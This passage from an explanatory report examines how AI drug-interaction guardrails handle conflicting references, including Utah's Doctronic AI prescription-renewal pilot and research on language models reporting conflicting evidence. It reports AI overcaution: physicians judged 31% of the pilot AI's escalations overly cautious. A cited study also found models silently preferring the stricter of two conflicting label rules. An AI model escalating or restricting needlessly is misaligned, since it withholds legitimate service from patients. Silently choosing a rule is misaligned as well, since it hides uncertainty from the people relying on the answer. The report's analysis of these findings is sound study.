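| Lexicomp only | 284 | 2% | 22% |
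| Drugs.com only | 382 | Under 1% | 6% |

The method favours Micromedex because more of its listings also appear in the other databases. This overlap makes the pairs in Micromedex seem more likely to be real, which raises Micromedex's estimated sensitivity in the next round. With 3,000 possible pairs, the estimate rises from 82% to 94%, and a guardrail that warned at a probability above 50% would warn only about pairs listed in both Micromedex and at least one other database. With 10,000 possible pairs, the same guardrail would follow the majority rule exactly.

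The choice between those totals is partly arbitrary. A builder could count only the pairs that patients took together, or the much larger number of pairs that their drugs could form. The same denominator problem affects kappa, and here it determines whether the guardrail warns about 63 pairs.

Even if the total is right, the "real" pairs are only the ones that the references tend to list together. These may be the most famous interactions rather than the most dangerous, because the calculation uses no information about whether patients were harmed.

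### When votes are not independent

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that the references make their errors independently. Suppose two references each list 10% of harmless pairs by mistake. If their errors are independent, both will list only 1% of harmless pairs. If one copies the other, both will list the same 10%, and the method will count the copied errors as independent confirmation.

Copying also undermines the majority rule. If two of three references are identical, every pair they list has at least two votes, while a pair that appears only in the third has one vote. The merged list is then the same as the copied reference, and the third has no effect.

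Three references provide too few counts to test the assumption. There are eight possible combinations of listings and omissions, but their counts add up to a known total, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each reference and the share of pairs that are real. It reproduces the anticoagulant counts exactly, but it could do so even if the references had copied from one another. Four references provide 15 independent counts for nine unknowns, so a poor fit could reveal a problem.

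Drugs.com seems the most likely to copy other references, because it gets its content from other publishers, though researchers list those publishers differently. Suriyapakorn and colleagues name Wolters Kluwer Health, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), Cerner Multum and Micromedex, and suggest that using these sources is why Drugs.com lists more interactions than Micromedex. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* names Lexicomp in place of its owner, Wolters Kluwer. Meakleartmongkol and colleagues name only ASHP, Multum and Micromedex, and Carollo and colleagues attribute the Drugs.com checker to Multum alone.

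Drugs.com's own pages explain most of the confusion. *About Us*, updated in November 2023, lists ASHP, Multum and Micromedex among the suppliers of the site's drug information as a whole. *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the interaction checker's database to Multum and other content, such as consumer information and images, to Micromedex. That page is undated and partly out of date, since it still describes Micromedex as part of Thomson, so the arrangement may have changed.

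The published comparisons also suggest that the Drugs.com checker doesn't simply include Micromedex's interactions. If it did, almost every pair in Micromedex would appear in Drugs.com, but 23% were missing in the metabolic syndrome study, 20% in the long COVID study and 63% in the anticoagulant study. Mismatched drug names could account for some of these gaps, but probably not most of them. A builder can therefore count Drugs.com and Micromedex as separate votes, but should not do so for Drugs.com and Multum, or for Lexicomp and UpToDate, whose interaction checkers have the same content.

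Separate editorial teams can make the same mistakes because they read the same drug labels and case reports. Giving each team one vote removes direct copies, but the teams still rely on the same sources. Agreement between three compendia is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies.

### When the specialist is outvoted

A majority vote can also reject a correct warning from a specialist reference. General compendia cover thousands of drugs, and their editors may miss an interaction that specialists in one disease know well. If two general references omit the interaction and one specialist reference lists it, the warning is dropped.

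The comparison of HIV and antimicrobial drugs covered Micromedex, Drugs.com and the Liverpool HIV interaction database, which specialises in HIV medicines. Together, the three databases listed 292 pairs among 93 drugs, and Liverpool listed 285 of them. For 76 pairs, Liverpool reported a potential interaction or advised against the combination, while the other two rated it minor or did not list it. A guardrail that required two ratings of moderate or higher would omit Liverpool's warning for all 76.

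The study does not establish that Liverpool was right. One of the 76 pairs is the HIV drug atazanavir with the antibiotic azithromycin. Both can affect heart rhythm, and atazanavir might also raise azithromycin levels, but nobody has studied the combination and the evidence is very weak. Another is ritonavir with darunavir, which doctors combine on purpose because ritonavir raises darunavir levels. The majority may be right to ignore some of these warnings.

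Weighted voting could keep a specialist reference of known accuracy from being outvoted. Suppose the specialist has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, while two general references each have a sensitivity of 40% in that field and a false alarm rate of 5%. If one pair in ten is dangerous and only the specialist lists a particular pair, the probability that it is dangerous is still about 68%, but the majority rule would not flag it.

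The Dawid-Skene method might not find those weights by itself. It estimates each reference's accuracy from how well it agrees with the others, so it can treat correct entries that appear only in a specialist reference as false alarms. In the anticoagulant example, it gave a low probability to most pairs that only one database listed, without any evidence about the interactions themselves. A builder could instead use the specialist reference's answer within its field, if someone has checked its accuracy there.

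### Databases that combine sources

*Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a study of Danish hospital patients, merged 15 sources of interaction data to compare the interactions with changes in patients' doses. The sources overlapped little and together listed 2,558,568 different interactions. The merged collection would be a poor warning list for a guardrail because one of the sources is the US list of interactions that don't justify interrupting a clinician. Under a union rule, those low-priority interactions would trigger warnings.

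*An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* puts DrugBank's descriptions next to figures from US drug labels on how much one drug changes a patient's exposure to another. It doesn't choose between them when they conflict. In 46% of the 3,779 label records, exposure did not change. Compendia rarely supply such evidence against an interaction, although unchanged exposure doesn't rule out additive effects. More than 99% of the DrugBank pairs had no label figures.

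Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2021) built DDInter, a free database, from 9,460 research papers and drug labels rather than by merging the ratings of existing compendia. They extracted interactions partly by software and added about 40,000 from an earlier Stanford study. The first version contained 236,834 interactions. At least two pharmacists reviewed each entry, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Pharmacists therefore resolve conflicts through expert judgement, rather than by counting votes, before anyone looks up a pair of drugs.

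DDInter's pharmacists graded interactions on a scale that follows DRUGDEX, a Micromedex product, so its grades should be easier to compare with Micromedex's than most other sources' grades. But about 18% of the entries in the first version had no severity rating. DDInter says it labels the severity of interactions from the Stanford study "unknown" because they lacked descriptions of how they work. A guardrail that blocked only major interactions would let all of these through.

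The current version, DDInter 2.0, has grown to 302,516 interactions between 2,310 drugs. These interactions share 8,398 descriptions of mechanisms and management, so each description covers about 36 drug pairs on average, and one mistake by the reviewers could affect many pairs. DDInter also gives builders only the final rating for each pair, which does not show whether the first two pharmacists agreed.

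## Sending conflicts to a human reviewer

When references disagree about a drug combination, a pharmacist or doctor can examine the patient's situation instead of choosing between the references. For example, a severity rating for citalopram with omeprazole is the same for a patient taking 10 mg of citalopram a day as for one taking 40 mg, but only the first patient is within Medsafe's limit for the combination.

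Micromedex rates the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac major, while Lexicomp rates it minor, but the risk depends on more than the dose. A pharmacist would ask how well the patient's kidneys work, since they help clear apixaban, and whether the patient will take diclofenac for three days or for years. The pharmacist might also suggest acetaminophen for the pain instead, which would make the disagreement between the ratings irrelevant.

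Other checks require a person to be present. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while an AI system that renews prescriptions online cannot.

The case for human review is therefore strong when the reviewer has this information and enough time to use it. A pilot in Utah shows how hard it is to provide both.

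### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Doctronic is a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions for Utah residents. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Utah waived some of its rules for the pilot, which began in January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. For a patient who takes both methadone and omeprazole, for example, it could renew only the omeprazole.

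The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The system first verifies the patient's identity and prescription, partly through Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies and recent medical events, and checks all the patient's medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. The agreement does not name a drug reference for this check or set a severity threshold.

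Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* names First Databank as the source for interaction screening. If anything raises a flag, the system connects the patient to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) also reports that the AI must escalate when it detects a potential interaction.

Part 3B of the agreement sets out the escalation protocol. A pharmacist can send any AI-generated renewal to a Doctronic physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. The system must also escalate automatically in three situations:

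- the case is more complex than preset safety thresholds allow
- the system detects conflicting information
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine.

In practice, "conflicting information" seems to mean conflicts about the patient, though it could also include a disagreement between drug references. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a mismatch in the patient's identity or record as an example. A system that screens through First Databank alone also has no second rating to compare. It will send a case of apixaban with diclofenac to a physician if First Databank flags the combination, but Micromedex's "major" rating can't trigger a review because the system never looks it up.

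Such gaps could be common. In the simulation by Fung and colleagues, Micromedex produced 120 more alerts per 1,000 prescriptions than First Databank, so at least that many had no counterpart in First Databank. Many of those alerts were probably unimportant, but a physician can't check which ones if the protocol escalates only flagged cases.

A pharmacist may be the first to notice a conflict. US pharmacies usually run their own interaction check before dispensing, and if their software uses a different reference, it may produce a warning that First Databank did not. The agreement requires Doctronic to label its renewals as AI-generated, so the pharmacist would know that a physician might not have looked at the prescription.

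The state has also proposed a way to escalate some cases without relying on any reference's rating. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) covers apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding. Before each renewal, the chatbot would ask whether the patient had recently started an NSAID or aspirin, and would send the case to a physician if the patient said yes. This works well for a few known dangers, but someone has to identify each one in advance.

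### How many cases physicians review

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. In the first two phases, physicians assess four things, including how effective the interaction screening is.

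Accounts differ on when phase one ends. The signed agreement and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* both put the limit at the first 250 patients overall, while Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that the 250 applied to each drug class. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the agreement so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve each move to phase two.

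The change makes the early reviews more useful for detecting interactions. With a single limit of 250 cases across all drugs, most could have involved common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs, and only a handful anticoagulants. Now physicians will review at least 250 prescriptions in each drug group before any of that group's renewals go straight to a pharmacy.

Even so, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare omissions. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 involves a serious interaction that First Databank does not list. The chance that 250 renewals include at least one such case is:

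1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Over 1,250 renewals, the chance rises to about 71%, but a physician who sees the case must also recognise the interaction. In phase three, each such case would have a 90–95% chance of getting no physician review, unless the patient, the pharmacist or another trigger prompted one.

Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The company must report complaints and any harm it learns of, and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases. These reports would show a rise in escalations or disagreements, but not how often another reference would have produced a warning, because the agreement doesn't require that comparison.

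### Results from the first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

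For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give roughly the following numbers, assuming that the physicians' verdicts apply to all the escalated cases.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed or wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

The physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. In most of the disagreements, they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response, but the state told the public that overcaution is appropriate in a new system.

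An earlier status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. That objection is especially strong for drug interactions. If First Databank omits an interaction and the physician doesn't know about it either, the system and the physician will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports how many cases involved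 an interaction.

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, when Perrone reported that the company expected to fully automate them soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

### What the reviewer can see

The memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares the information available to Doctronic with a full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A health record may also contain kidney and liver tests, potassium levels, blood pressure readings and notes from recent visits. Those notes could show that a doctor has stopped a drug whose prescription still appears active.

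Without this record, a physician reviewing an escalated case loses much of the advantage over a pair rating. The physician can question the patient or order a test, but if the kidney result is old or missing, a conflict over apixaban with diclofenac could remain unresolved for days. The memorandum acknowledges that incomplete information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot provides.

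The office considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free video appointment with a physician before the AI could renew a prescription. It instead recommended encouraging patients to accept one of these but letting them decline, because many people, including 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, have no regular doctor, and a strict requirement could exclude the patients who most need an easier way to renew. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often receive little scrutiny. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many medicines based on the pharmacy's own records.

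The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) took the opposite view. In an April 2026 letter, it warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were already reviewing every renewal. The board's argument supports reviewing all renewals, including those with no interaction warning. Escalating only conflicts between references would not address its concern, because a patient's treatment can become unsuitable even when no new drug is added.

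### How much work escalation creates

A builder could fix the single-source problem by adding more references and sending every disagreement to a pharmacist. In the anticoagulant study by Shareef and colleagues, 1,143 interaction pairs were listed in at least one of three databases, but only 39 appeared in all three with the same severity rating. A guardrail using those databases would send the other 1,104 pairs, or 96.6%, to the pharmacist.

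Each of those pairs occurred in at least one of the 130 prescriptions, so patients had an average of at least 8.5 conflicts each. At two minutes per conflict, the pharmacist would need at least 17 minutes per patient. These were hospital patients on about nine drugs each. People who use an online renewal service probably take fewer drugs and would have fewer conflicts, but the pharmacist would still have to review most of their listed interactions unless the sources disagreed much less often about their drugs.

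A narrower rule would escalate a pair only if the references imply different actions. Suppose the guardrail blocks any pair rated major and allows everything else, including pairs that a database omits. If one database rates a pair moderate, another rates it minor and the third omits it, the pair would go through without review because all three imply allowing it.

The published counts put the number of conflicts under this rule between 55 and 491. Among the 107 pairs that all three databases list, Micromedex rates 65 major, but all three rate only 10 major, so at least 55 pairs would need review. The three databases together produced 521 major warnings across all the prescriptions. At least 30 of these come from the 10 pairs that all three rate major, which need no escalation, so at most 491 remain.

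| When the guardrail escalates | Pairs escalated | Share of 1,143 |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in listing or severity | 1,104 | 97% |
| Some databases rate the pair major and others don't | 55 to 491 | 5–43% |
| All three list the pair but their ratings differ | 68 | 6% |

Under the narrower rule, the average patient would have at most 3.8 conflicts, less than half as many as before. The last rule in the table reduces the work further, but it excludes every omission, so it would not send the conflict over omeprazole with methadone to a reviewer.

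The result also depends on how the builder defines an action. A guardrail that compares severity ratings would send the combination of cabergoline and quetiapine to a reviewer, while one that compares management advice would block it without review. Carollo and Trifirò found better agreement on whether an interaction needs attention than on how much attention it needs, which suggests that classifying interactions only as "act" or "don't act" would produce fewer conflicts.

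Both rules assume that the guardrail can act safely when the references agree. But three references can all rate a combination moderate even though it would be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. Conflict between references should therefore be one trigger for human review, alongside abnormal test results and the patient's symptoms.

### When a system should abstain

Machine learning researchers have studied a general version of this problem, in which a system can decide a case or abstain and pass it to someone else. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed a system that abstains when its probability of error exceeds a fixed threshold. In later work on "learning to defer", including a 2018 paper by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, the decision also depends on how accurate the human is on each kind of case.

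Let *p* be the system's estimate of the probability that a combination is dangerous for this patient. If the system allows the combination, its probability of error is *p*. If it blocks the combination, its probability of error is 1 − *p*. A system that always takes the better option will therefore err with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Let *h* be the probability that the human errs on the same case and *c* the cost of the review, measured in errors. The system should defer if:

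*h* + *c* < min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose that one error is as costly as 50 reviews, so *c* is 0.02. The table applies the rule to invented figures.

| Case | System's error | Human's error | Human's error plus review cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole with methadone; pharmacist has magnesium level and electrocardiogram | 30% | 5% | 7% | Defer |
| Same combination; pharmacist has only the drug list | 30% | 29% | 31% | Don't defer |
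| Familiar combination that is nearly always safe | 1% | 3% | 5% | Don't defer |

In the second case, the pharmacist knows little more than the system does, so asking for the missing test results would help more than asking for the pharmacist's opinion. In the third, the pharmacist might introduce an error by misreading a routine case. The formula treats false alarms and missed dangers as equally bad, but a builder can give them different weights.

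The values are hard to find. A compendium does not supply *p*, and disagreement between references is only a rough substitute, because it may just mean that one database omits a drug. Estimating *h* requires cases where someone later learned whether the reviewer was right. Utah's published agreement rates can't be used for this, because they compare the AI with a physician, not with the patient's outcome.

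*h* also changes with the reviewer's workload. A pharmacist who sees four conflicts a day can look up each patient's results, but one who sees 400 may start dismissing conflicts, as prescribers do with frequent alerts. A builder with limited staff should therefore escalate the cases where human review reduces the expected error most, even if the formula favours escalating many others.

### Whether reviewers settle the matter

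Two reviewers often disagree about the same case. When a physician in the Utah pilot declined to approve a recommended renewal without more information, a second physician reviewed it. The first physician approved 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two approved 97%. The second physician therefore approved about two thirds of the cases that the first had not.

The 97% figure makes the AI look better than a balanced check would. Second physicians reviewed only the cases the first physician objected to, so their decisions could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 91%, they might have objected to some of those renewals.

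*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the Medical Board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion. It also means that when a case is escalated, the patient's result can depend on which physician is on duty.

Pharmacists also disagree with one another. The German hospital pharmacists who rated drug combinations for intensive care agreed on many more of them after a second round than after the first. A guardrail that sends a conflict to one pharmacist gets something like a first-round answer. A second opinion or a group discussion would make the answers more consistent but multiply the work. It still might not settle whether an interaction exists, since the 14 experts who judged identical evidence agreed poorly.

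Reviewers are more useful when the builder separates questions about the drugs from questions about the patient. Asking each pharmacist on duty to decide again whether omeprazole can affect a patient on methadone wastes time and produces inconsistent results. A panel could answer that general question once, record its reasons and revise the answer when new evidence appears. Reviewers would still have to check each time whether the particular patient's magnesium is low.

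If the panel decided that patients on methadone need a recent magnesium result and a normal electrocardiogram before they take omeprazole, the guardrail could check for both and send a patient to the pharmacist only if a result was missing or abnormal. The pharmacist would then spend time on that patient's heart rhythm instead of on the disagreement between Epocrates and Micromedex.

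## Telling the user that the references disagree

An AI system can also tell the user that the references disagree and explain why. This takes none of a pharmacist's time, and it keeps the answer from sounding more certain than the evidence allows. A chatbot that looks up omeprazole with methadone in one reference will report either a severe interaction or none, and the patient cannot tell from the answer that other references disagree.

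The user may also have information that the system lacks. Patients often know that they had a normal electrocardiogram last month, or that they also take a diuretic, which can lower magnesium. They are unlikely to mention either fact unless they learn why someone might consider the combination dangerous. They may discover the disagreement anyway, when the pharmacy's software produces a warning that the chatbot did not. If the chatbot had presented its verdict as settled, they would find it harder to trust the next time.

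### How a language model can report a conflict

Most of the relevant research is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The process would have four steps with drug references.

1. Retrieve the entries for the pair from several references, with their grounds and dates, and record whether each reference covers both drugs.
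2. Detect any conflict. Ordinary code can compare severity grades, but comparing written explanations takes a language model. The system in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) uses a small separate model to compare the evidence and write a conflict report. The main model receives the report, with instructions to state any uncertainty that it cannot resolve.
3. Classify the cause of the conflict.
4. Choose a form of answer, such as a direct answer, an explanation of the disagreement or a refusal to give a verdict.

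*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right form of answer depends on the type of conflict. It defines five types, including one for sources that agree. The last column below applies this scheme to drug references.

| Type | How the sources relate | Expected response | Example from drug references |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They give equivalent answers | Answer directly, without hedging | Every reference rates the pair major |
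| Complementary information | Their answers differ but can all be true | Combine them, without presenting a debate | One entry covers low doses and another high doses |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Their answers are incompatible | Describe the debate neutrally | Editors read the same thin evidence differently |
| Outdated information | Some answers are older than others | Use the newest and, optionally, mention the older ones | The 2019 and 2020 French ratings of paroxetine with tramadol |
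| Misinformation | At least one source is probably false | Ignore the false source | An entry based on a mistaken case report |

The scheme doesn't handle missing entries well. Cattan and colleagues don't count a document as part of a conflict if it is on the topic but doesn't answer the question. By that rule, a model would disregard the three checkers that have no entry for omeprazole with methadone, find that the other two agree, and tell the user, without hedging, that the interaction is severe. To prevent this, the builder has to turn each omission into an explicit statement, such as "Micromedex covers both drugs and lists no interaction between them".

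### Tests of models on conflicting sources

Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 questions, with about nine Google search results for each. Two annotators labelled the type of conflict for each question, and a third reviewed the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at identifying the type, with 65.3% accuracy. The table shows how often the same model, with extended reasoning switched on, responded in the expected way.

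| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model is told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With a plain prompt, the model usually failed to describe a real dispute fairly. In the sample of failures that the researchers read, it had presented only one view or strongly favoured one. The search results supported 96% of its factual sentences, so a builder who checks only whether each sentence matches a source would miss this failure. Asking the model to classify the conflict first doubled its score on disputes but slightly increased its errors when the sources agreed.

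Models can also give too much weight to the view that appears in the most documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 test cases built around ambiguous questions, such as the birth year of "Michael Jordan", who could be the basketball player or the professor. The cases mix documents supporting one to three valid answers with irrelevant documents and documents containing planted errors. A response passed only if it included every valid answer and no planted one. The best system assigned a separate copy of the model to each document and had the copies debate for up to three rounds. It passed only 34.4% of the cases, compared with 32.6% for the same model with a plain prompt.

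In a separate test with two valid answers and no errors, the plain-prompt score fell by up to 8% as the number of documents supporting one answer rose from one to three. The same bias could arise with drug references that share content, such as Lexicomp and UpToDate, because the model might count one editorial opinion twice.

Newer models still have trouble with conflicting studies. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four medical research abstracts. In 780 of the questions, the studies disagreed in a way the abstracts did not explain. On average, the models recognised about half of these conflicts and misread another 35% as differences that the study conditions could explain. A chatbot that made this mistake might tell a patient that two references differ because of the dose when their editors simply disagree.

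For these 780 questions, Zhang and colleagues expected models to choose the best-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Even when told the type of conflict and the rule for handling it, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. However, the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which may have lowered their scores.

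A neutral summary of both sides would fail the test by Zhang and colleagues but pass the one by Cattan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions where one conclusion was clearly better supported. For drug pairs like that, listing only the ratings leaves out a judgement that the evidence allows. The evidence on omeprazole with methadone is thin on both sides, so a neutral summary suits that pair better.

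Training can improve a model's decision about whether to answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to judge each document, classify the conflict and then answer or refuse. They scored correct refusals with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On 736 new examples, the untrained models scored at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.82.

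### Keeping disagreement as uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, designed a system that measures disagreement before the model writes its answer. A small language model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. For one passage, with *M* candidate answers and *E* as the total of its scores:

belief in an answer = its score / (*E* + *M*)

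uncertainty = *M* / (*E* + *M*)

Suppose the two candidates are "serious interaction" and "no serious interaction", and one reference scores 8 for the first and 0 for the second. Its belief in a serious interaction is 8/10, or 0.8, and its uncertainty is 0.2. A second reference has the opposite scores. To combine them, the system calculates the conflict *K* by multiplying the beliefs that contradict each other, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The combined uncertainty is:

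uncertainty₁ × uncertainty₂ + λ*K*

The setting λ, 0.6 by default, determines how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The system divides the rest of the conflict between the candidates according to the support that doesn't conflict. The classical method, Dempster's rule, instead discards the conflict and rescales what is left.

| | References agree | References conflict, Dempster's rule | References conflict, EvidentialRAG |
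|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a serious interaction | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Belief in no serious interaction | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Under Dempster's rule, two references that flatly contradict each other leave less uncertainty than either had alone. EvidentialRAG instead raises the uncertainty, to 0.42 in this example, and uses that value to choose the form of its answer. Below 0.35 the system answers directly, from 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains the disagreement, as it would here, and at 0.65 or above it declines to give a definite answer.

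Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on questions with unreliable or contradictory search results. They counted a response as successful if it acknowledged the disagreement, summarised the competing claims and did not commit too strongly to one. EvidentialRAG succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the best alternative and 12.1% for ordinary retrieval, but it still mishandled almost half of the conflicts. It made unsupported or contradicted claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for the best alternative.

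The method could also go wrong with more than two references because it adds them one at a time and gives later ones more weight. For the five checkers for omeprazole with methadone, suppose the system scores each severe rating as 8 for a serious interaction and each omission as 8 against. If it adds the two severe ratings first, the final uncertainty is 0.12 and it answers that there is no serious interaction. If it adds the three omissions first, the final uncertainty is 0.34 and it answers that there is one. Both values are below 0.35, so neither answer would mention the disagreement. A builder with only a few references could avoid this by disclosing a conflict whenever two of them imply different actions, whatever the combined score.

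### Tests with drug information

None of these tests used entries from competing drug references. The closest experiment is in *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which took rules from official US drug labels, such as the level of kidney function at which a dose must change. It paired each real rule with an altered version to make 166 conflicts, and asked nine models a question whose answer depended on which rule applied. The real rule was stricter in about half of the pairs.

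All nine models preferred the stricter rule, choosing it between 52% and 87% of the time. They chose the real rule 51% to 57% of the time, little better than guessing. A model settling a conflict between drug references may therefore behave much like a rule that always takes the highest rating, without any notice to the user. The models also seldom express uncertainty unprompted. When a follow-up experiment offered two models an explicit "uncertain" option, one chose it in about 6% of trials and the other in about 17%.

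Such conflicts already occur in medical assistants. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that retrieves passages from many authoritative sources. An audit found 16 cases where two passages gave conflicting advice. For example, one source advises a repeat dose of emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization's limit is two. The developers have not decided whether the system should prefer the local protocol, prefer the newest one, show both passages or flag the conflict, and want clinicians to help decide.

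### What clinicians need to see

US regulation gives developers a reason to show clinicians the grounds for a recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains when such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram trace
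- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends for the fourth criterion that developers describe the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the professional relevant facts about the patient and other known and unknown factors. A conflict between references seems a good example of an unknown factor. A doctor who sees only "major interaction" from Micromedex can review that entry but can't tell from it that Lexicomp rates the same pair of drugs minor.

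The four criteria don't require a second reference, though. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the new guidance more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. A developer could probably meet the fourth criterion by showing the basis for one reference's rating.

Showing the evidence is also not enough if the clinician has no time to read it. According to another National Law Review article, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor treating a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm cannot stop to compare two explanations, though they could when choosing a heartburn drug at a routine visit.

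The exemption covers only software for health professionals. A chatbot for patients doesn't qualify even if it discloses its sources, and the FDA's other digital health policies apply to it if it meets the definition of a device. The first criterion also limits what an exempt guardrail can do about methadone, because software that measures the QT interval from an electrocardiogram trace remains a device, however clearly it explains the result.

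### How patients respond to uncertainty

Patients may respond to uncertainty by questioning a wrong answer, which helps them, or by abandoning a medicine they need. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the first effect in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they copied fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

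Admitting uncertainty does not necessarily reduce trust much. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how 5,780 people reacted to uncertain facts and figures across five experiments. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. The topics included immigration and global warming, so people may react differently to a warning about their own medicine.

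Conflicting advice about medicines may do more harm. In a 2014 survey of arthritis patients by Carpenter and colleagues, most had received conflicting information about their medicines, and those who had received more of it were less likely to take them as prescribed. The survey can't show which caused which. But the possibility that conflicting information leads patients to stop their medicines matters for methadone, because a frightened patient who stops taking it may go into withdrawal or return to illicit opioids, and either could be worse than the interaction.

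### Two answers about omeprazole and methadone

Both sample answers below are for a patient on methadone who asks whether they can take omeprazole for heartburn. Both answers use the July 2023 ratings, and the first only lists them.

> INTERCheck WEB and Epocrates rate the interaction between omeprazole and methadone as severe. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com do not list an interaction.

The second adds the reasons and a next step.

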